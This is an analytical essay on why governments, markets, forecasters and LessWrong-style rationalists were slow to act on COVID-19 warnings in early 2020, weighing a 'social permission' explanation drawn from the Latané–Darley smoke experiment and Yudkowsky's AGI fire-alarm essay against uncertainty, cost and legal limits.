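# Early 2020 COVID-19 Responses as a Test of Social Permission to Act on Warnings

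## What was known between January and March 2020, and what social permission means

The coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes the disease COVID-19. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed the first clusters of cases in December 2019, and by the end of March 2020 laboratories had confirmed the virus in nearly every country. Much of the evidence that a pandemic was coming was public by the end of January, but most governments, companies and households outside East Asia changed little until March, when many changed a great deal within days. Governments in much of Europe and North America then imposed lockdowns, legal orders to stay at home except for listed purposes.

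One explanation for the wait is that people lacked social permission, the sense that they could act on a danger without others thinking them foolish, alarmist or disloyal. On this account, many people were worried in February, but few wanted to go first. The exceptions were the early movers, the people, firms and governments that took a burdensome or visible precaution before most comparable ones did. The idea of social permission draws on a 1968 psychology experiment and a 2017 essay about artificial intelligence (AI), which is partly why people who disagree about the risks of AI also disagree about what happened in early 2020.

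Whether the explanation is right depends first on what people could have known, and when.

### The public evidence

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020), the United Nations' health agency, published a dated log of its own actions. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for US legislators, covers events up to the end of January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which held an inquiry at the request of WHO's member states, published a longer narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

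| Date | What became public | What was still uncertain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause | What the pathogen was, and whether it passed between people | Congressional Research Service |
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in Shanghai posted the virus's genome online; Chinese media reported a first death | Whether it passed between people. On 14 January WHO relayed a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that it did, while calling limited spread possible | Congressional Research Service; WHO |
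| 13 January | Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan | How many mild or symptomless cases nobody had found | WHO |
| 20 January | China confirmed spread from person to person and infections among medical workers | How easily the virus spread | Congressional Research Service |
| 23 January | The Wuhan lockdown began, with 581 cases and 17 deaths on record | The fatality rate. WHO's expert committee split evenly on whether this was an international emergency | Independent Panel; WHO |
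| 30 January | WHO declared an international emergency, with 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China | The fatality rate, and whether people without symptoms often passed the virus on | WHO |
| Around 21 February | Outbreaks came to light in Iran and in Lombardy, in northern Italy | How far the virus had spread unseen in countries that tested mainly travellers | Independent Panel; WHO |
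| 11 March | WHO used the word "pandemic", with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries | The true number of infections, and so the share of infected people who died | Independent Panel; WHO |

Dividing deaths by cases gave a poor first estimate of the fatality rate. On 23 January it was 2.9 per cent. By 30 January China had reported 170 deaths, which is 2.2 per cent of the 7,818 confirmed cases in that day's WHO situation report, but less than 0.9 per cent of the 20,000 or more confirmed and suspected cases given in the inquiry's main report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). The true rate would be lower than these figures if many mild infections went untested, and higher if many of the patients who were still ill later died. The range was wide, but every estimate in it was alarming. Even at 0.5 per cent, lower than any of them, a country of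 60 million people in which half caught the virus would lose 150,000.

Spread without symptoms also mattered, because it determines whether screening travellers for fever can work. On 4 February, WHO staff said that people without symptoms might shed the virus, but that WHO needed more detailed studies. On 2 April, WHO first reported on evidence that people could pass on the virus before falling ill. (Later reviews estimated that, on average, 17 to 20 per cent of infected people never develop symptoms.) A health official who followed WHO closely in February could honestly have believed that finding and isolating sick people would be enough.

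The Independent Panel warned against treating the right course as obvious in hindsight, given how little anyone can know about a new disease. It still concluded that the declaration of 30 January should have made the threat clear to every country, and it called the weeks that followed "a lost month". It also thought that WHO could have told countries in January to assume the virus was spreading between people until the evidence indicated otherwise. To a casual reader, "no clear evidence" suggested roughly the opposite. Ignorance is therefore a fair defence for much of January, but a weaker one for each week after that.

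### What a week's delay does

Waiting does little harm when a danger grows slowly, but an unchecked epidemic grows exponentially. The useful measure of its speed is the doubling time, which is how long the number of infections takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* days, infections grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* days.

If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about 5.0. If they double every five days, the factor is 2^(7/5), or about 2.6. Starting a measure that stops growth outright a week earlier therefore leaves about 80 per cent fewer people infected at the faster rate and about 62 per cent fewer at the slower one. A town with 100 infections that waits three weeks ends up with 12,800 at the faster rate and about 1,840 at the slower one. Forty-one days passed between WHO's emergency declaration and its use of the word "pandemic",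 long enough for unchecked infections to grow by a factor of nearly 300 even if they doubled every five days.

Nobody outside China could be sure of the doubling time in early February. WHO's log lists 98 cases outside China on 30 January and 176 on 4 February, a doubling time of about six days. WHO's situation report from the time lists only 82 cases for 30 January, which would make the doubling time four and a half days. Both counts mostly reflected how many people had flown out of Wuhan and how many of them had been tested.

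Reported cases also lag behind infections. If infections double every three days and take ten days to appear in the official count, the true number is about ten times the reported one, even in a country that eventually finds every case.

This puts people who act early in an awkward position. A precaution does the most good when the local case count is near zero, which is also when it looks most eccentric. If it works, there is little evidence afterwards that it was needed.

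### Smoke, alarms and permission

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) provides the classic evidence that people will sit through a danger for the sake of appearances. Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, though it grew thick enough to make them cough. If each participant had acted independently at the lone student's rate, at least one would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups.

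This is usually called pluralistic ignorance, a state in which people privately worry but stay calm in public, and each reads the others' calm as evidence of safety. The students may not have been privately worried, though. Those who had stayed put told the experimenters that they had decided it was not a fire. They suggested steam, or vapour from the air conditioning, and two of them proposed a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have suspected a fire and hidden their suspicion, or the calm faces around them may have changed what they believed. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. The difference matters for 2020 because in the second case social pressure has changed the belief itself, leaving no hidden worry for a historian to find.

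The finding also comes from only eight groups, and it concerns each person's readiness to act, not whether help arrives. *Bystander Effect*, an overview that cites a 2019 study of security-camera footage by Philpot and colleagues, reports that somebody is more likely to step in when more people are watching. One or two volunteers are enough in a street fight, but slowing a virus takes a large part of the population, so even mild reluctance in each person can do much more damage.

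Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* used the experiment to develop a theory of warnings. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay more than two years before the pandemic. Yudkowsky argued that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms turn out to be nothing. Yet people leave when an alarm rings and stay seated when they see smoke, so a lack of evidence cannot be what keeps them there. In his view, the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, which lets people leave without losing face.

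This gave the AI debate its special sense of "fire alarm", an event that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is socially acceptable. Yudkowsky claimed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, would never have one, because every sign of its approach would be open to argument. His essay also claims that people who hesitate think they are unsure about the fire, when they are really troubled that others might disagree. If that is right, asking people why they waited in 2020 will not settle the matter, since they may honestly give the wrong reason. The blogger Jacob Falkovich applied the same experiment to the virus in "Seeing the Smoke", in late February 2020.

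Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, accepted part of this in a 2021 reply. Grace tentatively agreed that people hold back because they expect others to judge them for showing fear, which Grace called "fear shame", but doubted that alarms work mainly by reducing it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and participants who sat with unmoved actors still stayed where they were. Grace suggested that when alarms do get people outside, it may be because they wake people who are asleep, or because they provide evidence people can cite without having to defend their own judgement about a smell. In a school or dormitory, an authority enforces the alarm, and people who stay inside get in trouble. Leaving may also be the norm among cooperative people, or something people committed to beforehand, when saying so showed no fear. An alarm can also give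 people an excuse unrelated to fear, such as an unbearable noise or a frail mother who insists on going outside.

Most of these can work gradually. Grace describes groups normally responding to danger by trading remarks, each slightly more or less worried than the last, until they settle on leaving or staying, with a few brave people accepting the embarrassment of being early. Yudkowsky describes people who stay stuck in the room until an alarm goes off. Grace also notes that people who write safety rules at a distance, long before any emergency, do not look frightened when they write them. This supports using a pre-agreed trigger, which is a condition set in advance, in a law, plan or promise, that requires action when it is met.

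WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the inquiry found that governments had not understood that this was the strongest alarm WHO's director-general could issue. The word "pandemic" did get their attention, but it had no standing at the time in the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such warnings. This finding is consistent with Yudkowsky's theory, since an alarm that few people recognise cannot create common knowledge, but Grace's list explains it better. WHO could advise governments but not compel them, and few had tied the declaration to a step they were then bound to take. It is also doubtful how much effect the word "pandemic" had by itself. The Independent Panel noted that by the time WHO used it, many governments already faced widespread cases at home or hospitals filling with desperately ill patients.

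### Other reasons to wait

Permission has serious competitors, and several of them could hold for the same person in the same week.

| Reason for waiting | What the person or government believed | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | The danger is small, or will stay far away | Illness and deaths close to home |
| Honest uncertainty | It may be grave, but the evidence does not settle it | Better data, such as a firmer fatality rate |
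| Cost | It is real, but acting now costs more than waiting | A cheaper precaution, compensation, or a higher risk |
| Lack of legal powers | It is real, but somebody else has to give the order | A new law, or a declaration that unlocks old ones |
| Fear of causing panic | It is real, but alarming the public would do harm | Public alarm that has already begun |
| Lack of permission | It is real, but acting would look foolish, alarmist or disloyal | Other people acting, or a respected body telling them to |

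The most thorough official account, by the Independent Panel, explains February without the last row, social permission. The panel said that most countries did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and that "wait and see" looked less costly than acting while they were unsure how bad it would be. This explanation combines disbelief, uncertainty and cost. It doesn't mention embarrassment, but that is weak evidence against it, since a government is unlikely to tell an inquiry that it feared ridicule. Still, the panel's explanation covers much of what happened, and an argument for adding social permission has to identify something it leaves unexplained.

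Law was also an obstacle. The panel called the International Health Regulations a conservative instrument that puts more weight on what states should not do than on what they should. Under them, WHO's expert committee had to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing, with no intermediate warning. On 23 January, several members were reluctant to declare an emergency because they thought they had too little information. Equipment was also scarce. In early February, WHO's director-general warned of waits of four to six months for face masks and protective suits, so some of those who wanted to act lacked the supplies to do so. On 24 February, a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" for the measures China had used.

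Fear of causing panic is the hardest of these to separate from a lack of permission. A minister may play down a threat to prevent panic buying or to avoid being blamed for it, and the speech will be the same in both cases. In principle, a minister trying to prevent panic buying would still prepare hard in private, while one afraid of blame might not dare to prepare at all.

At the other end, a lack of social permission becomes outright punishment. On 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang for spreading allegedly false statements after he shared a lab report with former classmates in a private chat group. Li later caught the virus and died on 7 February. The reprimand was a threat from the state rather than a case of social awkwardness, though colleagues who heard of it presumably learned that they too could be punished for speaking up.

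### Telling the explanations apart

If people failed to act on warnings because they lacked social permission, they should have been more worried in private than their public actions showed. People who thought the danger was small would show no such gap. The best evidence is what people wrote or did at the time, such as internal emails, purchases or trades, because people can easily come to believe afterwards that they were worried all along. A gap could also have other causes, since an official who lacked legal powers or feared a panic would show one too. Social pressure could also have played a part where there was no gap. If Latané and Darley were right about how calm spreads, some people who would have acted if they had been alone never became worried, because the people around them seemed calm.

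If fear of looking afraid held people back, visible precautions should also have lagged behind invisible ones. Someone with that fear could still buy extra tins of food or sell some shares, but would put off wearing a mask or cancelling a party. Vaccine research may be an example of this pattern, since starting it early carried little risk of ridicule. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds early work on vaccines, was backing its first candidates by 20 January, when fewer than 600 cases were known worldwide. But the coalition also had money, a mandate and a list of diseases to prepare for, so cost and legal powers would explain its speed equally well. A fair test would compare precautions of similar cost, and visible ones tend to cost more. Cancelling a conference, for example, costs far more than quietly ordering hand sanitiser for it.

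The third sign is that people act when others do, without new evidence about the virus. Economists and sociologists call the result a cascade, in which each actor moves partly because others have moved. If a company resisted closing its offices for weeks, then closed them on the same afternoon as its main rival, with no change in the local case count, uncertainty about the disease would poorly explain the timing. However, a rival's decision is itself a kind of evidence, because the rival may know something. It can also change the incentives, since a conference is worth less to the remaining participants once its largest exhibitors have pulled out. By the second week of March, there was fresh news of the virus almost every afternoon, so the clearest cases should come from February. They should also involve people who needed nobody's authority and could take precautions for little money, which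 makes private households a good place to begin.

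## Private individuals who prepared in February 2020

Accounts of people who prepared early in February 2020 most often mention bloggers, programmers and readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays and whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Some stocked up on dry food and soap that month, and some cancelled large gatherings. One household stocking up is unlikely to start a panic, so private individuals who waited probably did so because of disbelief, uncertainty or a lack of social permission.

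### "Seeing the Smoke"

The group's best-known warning is Jacob Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), which appeared on the blog Putanumonit on 27 February and on LessWrong the next day. Falkovich thought that the wish not to look odd in front of one's peers overrides most other incentives. "People would rather get sick than be weird," he wrote. He also wrote that journalists would rather miss the story of the decade than publish an alarmist article, and that traders would rather miss billions in profit than look odd.

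He wrote, "I am now giving you permission to do something about COVID-19." He chose not to add any facts about the virus, since readers who followed the news could judge for themselves. Those who had been watching other people for a cue could take one from him, because he had already put his own reputation at stake. He told readers to buy food, soap and medicine, and to set household triggers in advance for changing their routines or staying at home.

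Falkovich's preparations were modest. On 17 February, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Falkovich, who had not actively traded a share in ten years, thought about the question for some time, then sold a tenth of his shares and started buying respirators and beans. By the time he published his essay, he had a month of supplies at home and was holding off on booking flights for an April trip. The essay was the only step he describes that was hard to keep private, and it came about ten days after he began preparing. Someone afraid of looking afraid would act in that order, but so would someone who was merely unsure, because beans are cheap and keep for years.

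Cost does little to explain why people did not prepare. Falkovich put a month of dry food and disinfectant wipes at about $100, and a household would eventually use most of it. A day before him, Spencer Greenberg (2020), who runs the website Clearer Thinking, had advised readers to consider preparing. He cited forecasts from Metaculus, a site where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. The volunteers put the chance that the virus would infect at least a billion people by the end of the year at 9 per cent. Even at a fatality rate of 0.5 per cent, a billion infections would mean 5 million deaths.

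Commenters on the essay gave various reasons for waiting. One agreed that basic preparation was obviously correct, but added that it was extremely likely to make Falkovich "look foolish in six months". Another had taken the virus less seriously because warnings about it kept appearing on far-right websites, and a third had no space to store food.

A reader in Australia wrote some weeks later that Falkovich's essay was the first thing to make them take the virus seriously. They stocked up and took their child out of school while the schools were still open, which is good evidence that the essay changed what at least one person did. This reader had assumed that calm markets meant there was nothing to worry about, so they had not been hiding a worry. Falkovich says that most people who answered Yudkowsky's question also trusted the markets over their own judgement. Latané and Darley thought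 that calm faces had changed what their students believed about the smoke, and calm markets seem to have had a similar effect here.

### The price of being early

Falkovich was right that people who acted early could expect some ridicule. By 6 February, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put a sign on its office doors asking visitors not to shake hands, and Business Insider reported on a photograph of it that a technology researcher had posted. On 13 February, Vox's technology site Recode published an article on the tech industry's fears. Stanford Global Health (2020), one of whose fellows Recode had quoted, summarised the article as saying that the industry was worrying even though local officials said the virus was contained for now. VICE then remarked that the business leaders involved had "no medical expertise to speak of" and pointed out that the Centers for Disease Control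 and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, did not advise people to avoid contact with those who had no symptoms.

VICE described the guidelines correctly, and nobody had yet settled how often people without symptoms spread the virus. Even so, reporters found a handshake ban strange enough to write about, though it places almost no burden on a firm. Falkovich took the Recode article as mockery, which a large investment firm can ignore more easily than a junior employee can. A physicist wrote in a comment on a colleague's blog about telling a faculty lunch in mid-February that cancelling the American Physical Society's March meeting would be a good idea. Several people laughed, and the head of department accused the physicist of "fear-mongering" in front of everyone.

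Much of the press was telling readers to worry about influenza instead. In late January, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Keeping perspective on the coronavirus outbreak* (2020) quoted the epidemiologist Michael Mina, who saw no evidence yet that the new virus was more virulent than seasonal flu. It also reported 80 deaths among 2,798 patients, or 2.9 per cent; the usual figure for flu is about 0.1 per cent. Mina's view was still reasonable, since the early count may have missed many mild cases. In mid-February, KFF Health News also compared the virus with flu, noting that flu could kill as many as 61,000 Americans in a season, but warned that the Chinese figures were suspect.

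The comparison was weak because it set a familiar yearly toll against the first weeks of an outbreak that was doubling. Falkovich illustrated this with a well-known puzzle about lily pads. If a patch doubles every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47 and only about a thousandth on day 38. At that point, an observer could truthfully report that algae were the bigger problem.

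Some coverage went further than reassurance. In January, Vox tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." TheWrap's *Vox Deletes January Tweet About Coronavirus That Really Has Not Aged Well* reported the tweet's removal in March, when more than 600 Americans had died. The blogger Scott Alexander collected other examples in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, including a Daily Beast complaint that a virus with no American deaths was dominating the headlines. *The Only Thing They (Don't) Fear*, an essay from 22 February 2020, called the first warnings against overreaction prudent but objected that they continued long after the news had changed.

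Yet the press was not unanimous. On 6 February, a week before the handshake article, Vox's own Kelsey Piper wrote that a bad outcome was possible. BuzzFeed News' *Three Scenarios* included a global pandemic that killed millions, and a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion complained at the time of "too much false reassurance". Anyone who wanted a respectable source to justify buying extra food could have found one in the first week of February.

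People who prepared in February 2020 might have had trouble getting others to notice the warnings. A LessWrong member who later reviewed the New York Times' coverage found 85 articles on the virus from 1 to 7 February and judged two of them crucial in hindsight. One of the two reported that the virus looked increasingly like a pandemic. Someone who read that article had good information but no reason to think their colleagues had read it too, so the article could not create common knowledge.

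### Believing it and not acting

The most direct evidence of a gap between belief and action comes from *On "armchair epidemiology"*, a blog post of 30 March by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He wrote that a friend had emailed him on 4 February to ask about the virus, and that he had replied two minutes later that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now, though the virus was worth watching. By the middle or end of the month, his friends had persuaded him that millions of people might die, and he said so on Facebook. He took a few more weeks to act as though it were true. Shortly before he wrote the post, the same friend told him that both her parents had the disease and that her father had gone to the emergency room.

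Aaronson blamed his emotions more than his reasoning, and told a commenter that he was too afraid of embarrassment to serve as an early warning system. He describes the gap between his words and his actions convincingly, but explains it less convincingly. He had already risked embarrassment by announcing on Facebook that millions might die. Fear of ridicule should have led him to stock up privately and post nothing. It seems more likely that he accepted the estimate without quite believing it. He wasn't hiding any worry on 4 February either, since by his own account he had given the virus no thought before the email arrived. He was in the habit of taking his cues from mainstream authorities, which had usually served him well.

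Aaronson had described the same problem before the worst of the pandemic, so the evidence for it doesn't rest only on his later memory, which guilt can distort. On 12 March, he published *First it came for Wuhan*, a guest essay by a reader, Ebin, and some commenters objected that it would only spread panic. Aaronson replied that many people understood what was about to happen but had not brought their behaviour "even a quarter of the way into alignment with it", and that he was still struggling with this himself. The next day, Austin had its first confirmed cases, the university closed its campus and his family stayed at home.

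On 9 March, one of his readers, who later described this in a comment, asked friends on social media how many Americans would die of the virus that year. The commenter reasoned that everyone would catch it and 1 per cent would die, which comes to about 3 million people. That sounded crazy, so the commenter "chickened out" by a factor of a hundred and posted 30,000. This is close to what the permission account predicts, a public estimate tamer than the private one. But the commenter also admitted feeling, despite the arithmetic, that somebody would come to the rescue, so the public figure may have been closer to what they really expected.

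### Was the group early?

Rationalists have often told the story of February 2020 as a success, and some take it as a reason to trust their judgement on other matters. Sceptics have called it a myth. Their case rests on what everybody else was doing, for which there are several polls, including one by Morning Consult in the United States and Ipsos' *Majority of Canadians (87%) Aware of the Coronavirus* (2020). Two more come from February: Angus Reid Institute's *Half of Canadians taking extra precautions as coronavirus continues to spread* and KFF's *Most Americans are Concerned That There Will Be a Major Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020). For the forum itself, the best list of early posts is in a LessWrong thread titled *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*

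| When | The wider public and officials | LessWrong and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | 37 per cent of Americans very concerned about spread in the US (Morning Consult); 16 per cent of Canadians saw a threat to themselves or their family (Ipsos); shops in several North American cities sold out of masks | A thread for "preppers", people who stock up for disasters; a post on a sister forum giving a chance above 2 per cent of more than 50 million deaths within a year |
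| Early February | Half of Canadians taking extra precautions (Angus Reid Institute) | A post on washing hands; some members stocking up and cancelling large gatherings, according to Putanumonit |
| Mid-February | 55 per cent of Americans concerned about a major US outbreak (KFF) | A question about lasting disability in survivors; a request for help with forecasts |
| 25–26 February | San Francisco declared an emergency; the CDC warned that disruption to daily life might be severe; Canada's health minister advised people to stock up on food and medicine | The top answer to a question about a workshop advised cancelling once officials had confirmed US spread and begun announcing measures such as school closures; Greenberg's advice to consider preparing |
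| 27–29 February | Shoppers emptied shelves at a Costco in Oregon | Falkovich's essay; new posts on the virus rose from about one a day to four or five |

Falkovich gave his readers permission to prepare two days after the CDC had told Americans to do so. On the day he published, The New York Times' *How Bad Will the Coronavirus Outbreak Get?* (2020) quoted the paper's health reporter saying that "a lot of us might die". The LessWrong member who reviewed the newspaper's coverage concluded that the essay had roughly kept pace with it, and described the essay as "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke" rather than seeing smoke. According to the alarm-bell thread, LessWrong had six posts on the virus up to 20 February and was about a week behind the stock market.

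Defenders reply that the rationalists should be compared with the people around them, not with newspapers and virologists. One rationalist in Massachusetts remembered being certain, weeks before any friends or co-workers were, that ordinary life was about to stop, and unsettling them by insisting on it. Another defence is that the group deserves credit for acting on a small chance of disaster, not for noticing the virus first. The LessWrong member Wei Dai, for example, bet against the stock market. Sceptics answer that millions of people who had never heard of LessWrong could tell similar stories, and that people seldom write about the bets they lost.

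Counting posts may also miss what people did. One member told the alarm-bell thread that they had been frightened early and had prepared, but had posted no warning on LessWrong or Facebook. They said they were busy with chores and thought others could draw the same conclusion from public information, and that embarrassment played no part. Many of the discussions happened privately, among friends or in shared houses. The thread's author doubted that this could explain such a sudden jump in posts at the end of February, and thought that most members, the author included, had been waiting for other people to tell them there was a catastrophe.

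The polls have the opposite weakness, since they mostly record what people told pollsters. Respondents to the Morning Consult survey also reported surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika, though less than about the new virus. Results also depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Most Americans think novel coronavirus is a real threat, poll says* (Santhanam, 2020) reported that two-thirds of Americans called the virus a real threat in early February. But AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020) found the same month that few were very concerned about catching it, and that more were at least somewhat worried about flu.

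The Angus Reid survey is more useful because it asked about behaviour. Half of Canadians were taking extra precautions, but Daily Hive (2020) reported from the same poll that seven in ten thought the threat "largely overblown". At least a fifth of Canadians must have been in both groups. They may have taken the danger seriously at home but played it down in conversation, as the permission account would suggest. Or they may have thought that washing their hands more often was worthwhile even if the risk was small. Only 12 per cent were avoiding public places more than usual, and 4 per cent were using public transport less, but these precautions are more inconvenient as well as more visible.

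The surviving evidence shows that some rationalists prepared in early February, and that their forum as a whole did not sound a loud alarm until the last days of the month. It cannot show that they were quicker than similar people elsewhere. Testing that would have required asking rationalists and the public the same questions on the same dates, say in late January and again in mid-February, about purchases and cancelled plans as well as worry, ideally with receipts. A fair comparison group would have similar education and jobs, since a programmer who can work from home gives up less by staying there. Nobody seems to have collected such data.

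### Permission from fellow dissenters

Falkovich credited rationality, as a teachable skill, with helping people notice warning signs and react. A commenter on Putanumonit disagreed, writing that the math was easy and that the community's real contribution was company. Someone whose friends are all buying respirators does not feel odd buying one. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people often went along with a group's wrong answer, but were much more willing to dissent when at least one other person agreed with them.

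If that is right, the case supports the idea of social permission more than the idea that rationalists were unusually independent. They would have needed permission as much as anyone, but would have got it sooner, from a smaller circle. One member wrote in the alarm-bell thread that preparation among the rationalists they knew had spread largely through friends, which was less help to people without such ties. The rush of posts after 27 February also resembles a cascade, though bad news was arriving from Iran and Italy in the same days, and friends who pass on a warning usually give their reasons too.

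By contrast, a user of the question-and-answer site MetaFilter had to ask strangers. *Why wouldn't the Wuhan scenario play out in my city?* (2020), posted on 7 February, begins apologetically with "Is this a silly question?" Other users took it seriously, and this one friendly forum was apparently enough to make the question respectable. One reply cited an article in the medical journal The Lancet warning that large overseas cities with close transport links to China could also have major outbreaks.

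The presence of other people should matter less for precautions they can't see. If people held back in February mainly because they feared looking odd, that fear should have had little effect on investors, who could sell shares privately and profit by being right before everyone else.

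## Financial markets and forecasters

Investors can act in private, and some forecasters are scored only on accuracy, so both groups are a rough control for the fear of looking foolish. If they were late too, a lack of social permission cannot fully explain the delay.

The control is imperfect because many investors manage other people's money. A fund manager who sold on 31 January would have missed a 5 per cent rise in less than three weeks and had to explain this to clients. But a market is more like the street fight than the epidemic, because a few willing investors with enough money can move a price by themselves.

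### The path of share prices

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies.

| Date in 2020 | S&P 500 at close | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | 3,330 | China had not yet confirmed spread from person to person |
| 31 January | 3,226 | WHO had declared an international emergency |
| 19 February | 3,386, a record | Reported new cases in China were falling |
| 28 February | 2,954 | Outbreaks had come to light in Iran and Italy |
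| 2 March | 3,090 | Investors expected central banks to cut interest rates |
| 23 March | 2,237, the low | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced new support for company borrowing |

The January fall was about 3 per cent, and prices had recovered by the end of the first week of February. Tuck School of Business' *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic* notes that the record high came four weeks after health officials confirmed the first American case. Econbrowser's *Will the Coronavirus Lead to Global Recession?* called the market "remarkably unconcerned" until 24 February, the first day of heavy selling. By its low on 23 March, the index had lost 34 per cent.

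Chinese investors had reacted sooner. According to *ESG Performance and Stock Price Volatility in Public Health Crisis*, the main index of large Chinese companies dropped from about 4,200 to 3,700 when trading resumed on 3 February after the Lunar New Year holiday. American investors could see that drop but still bid US shares up to a record.

Investors were already reacting to the virus before the market fell in late February. Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, compared the share prices of American companies within the same industries. Up to 21 February, companies that bought from or sold to China returned about 2.3 per cent less than similar companies without such ties. From 24 February, investors marked down companies with large debts or little cash, which were least able to survive a long loss of income. Companies tied to China then stopped lagging,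 since the outbreak there was easing. The average company's shares fell 38.8 per cent between 2 January and 20 March, with nearly all of the fall in the last four weeks.

For a month, investors priced the virus as a disruption to trade with China, and only afterwards as a threat to business at home. Ramelli and Wagner found that the virus first came up on an American company's conference call on 22 January, when United Airlines presented its earnings. Executives were therefore discussing it in public a month before most of the selling, whereas quiet selling should have come first if embarrassment had been the obstacle.

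Prices lagged events even after the crash began. *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) examines the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, calculated from option prices. Traders can also buy futures, which are bets on where the VIX will stand on a later date. These normally cost more than a neutral forecast would justify, because they work as insurance against a crash. On 2 March, the VIX stood at 33, and Cheng's statistical model forecast a little over 30 for 18 March, but the futures for that date cost only 26. On 12 March, the day after WHO used the word "pandemic", the forecast was 65 and the futures cost 58. By this measure, insurance was too cheap even when there was no longer any embarrassment in wanting it.

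Cheng found a similar pattern throughout the history of these futures, strongest in the 2008 financial crisis. Traders feel no shame about discussing a banking crisis, so the reason they are slow to price one probably has little to do with how alarm about a disease looks to others.

### What forecasters expected

Superforecasters are volunteers whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues selected for their record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of this research, sells their forecasts. On 20 February, the superforecasters gave a 3 per cent chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. They saw no reason to change this forecast over the next two weeks, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), the public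 version of the question, records that WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

The estimate was less absurd than it looks now. By 20 February, WHO had counted about 75,000 cases in China, where growth had slowed, and about 1,000 elsewhere. For the total to pass 200,000, reported cases outside China had to grow more than a hundredfold in 29 days, doubling about every four days. They had been doubling about every six days since the end of January. The question was also about reported cases, so a forecaster who expected a catastrophe might still have doubted that countries would test enough people to record it.

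It is harder to defend the forecasts from March, by which time Italy and Iran had large outbreaks. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), published on 13 March, put the chance of passing 200,000 at 13 per cent, with one week left. The accompanying commentary took the latest count of 125,288, assumed that about 7,000 more cases would arrive each day and came to around 190,000. But 7,000 was a rise of about 6 per cent in a day. Growth of 6 per cent a day for eight days leads to almost exactly 200,000, and the epidemic outside China was speeding up. At that point the chance should have been close to even, or better. (Superforecasters did well later on. In Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, Tetlock credited experts with warning of the basic danger but thought they might be slower to adapt as the crisis changed.)

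The volunteer forecasters on Metaculus gave more weight to the possibility of disaster. The site's first question about the virus, Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), opened on 19 January with a range that stopped at 100,000 infections. When it closed on 10 February, forecasters thought it 79 per cent likely that the answer lay above that range. A replacement question, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), went up to a billion. Early on, forecasters put the chance of a higher total at about 7 per cent. The figure was still only 9 per cent when Greenberg quoted it in late February, but it had reached 29 per cent when the question closed on 28 March. The answer turned out to be above a billion.

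Their forecasts of deaths were more lopsided. Around the start of February, the median forecast for the end of the year rose from about 3,500 deaths to about 10,000, according to comments on *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a January post by the forecaster Matthew Barnett. The same forecasters gave a 2 to 3 per cent chance of more than 100 million. Metaculus' *How many people will die* (2020) eventually settled on 5.08 million, about 500 times that later median. Yet a 2 per cent chance of 100 million deaths adds 2 million to the average outcome by itself, so anyone who looked past the middle of the forecast could see a disaster in it. (How to act on such a small chance is a separate question.)

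Forecasters were good at predicting the next case count. In *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported*, Tamay (2020) asked them for the worldwide total on 17 February. Their final forecast was 75,500, and the actual total was 71,810. On a similar question from Tamay for 2 March, they forecast 94,100, and the actual total was 89,197. Both forecasts were slightly too high, so they don't suggest that forecasters lowered their numbers to seem calm.

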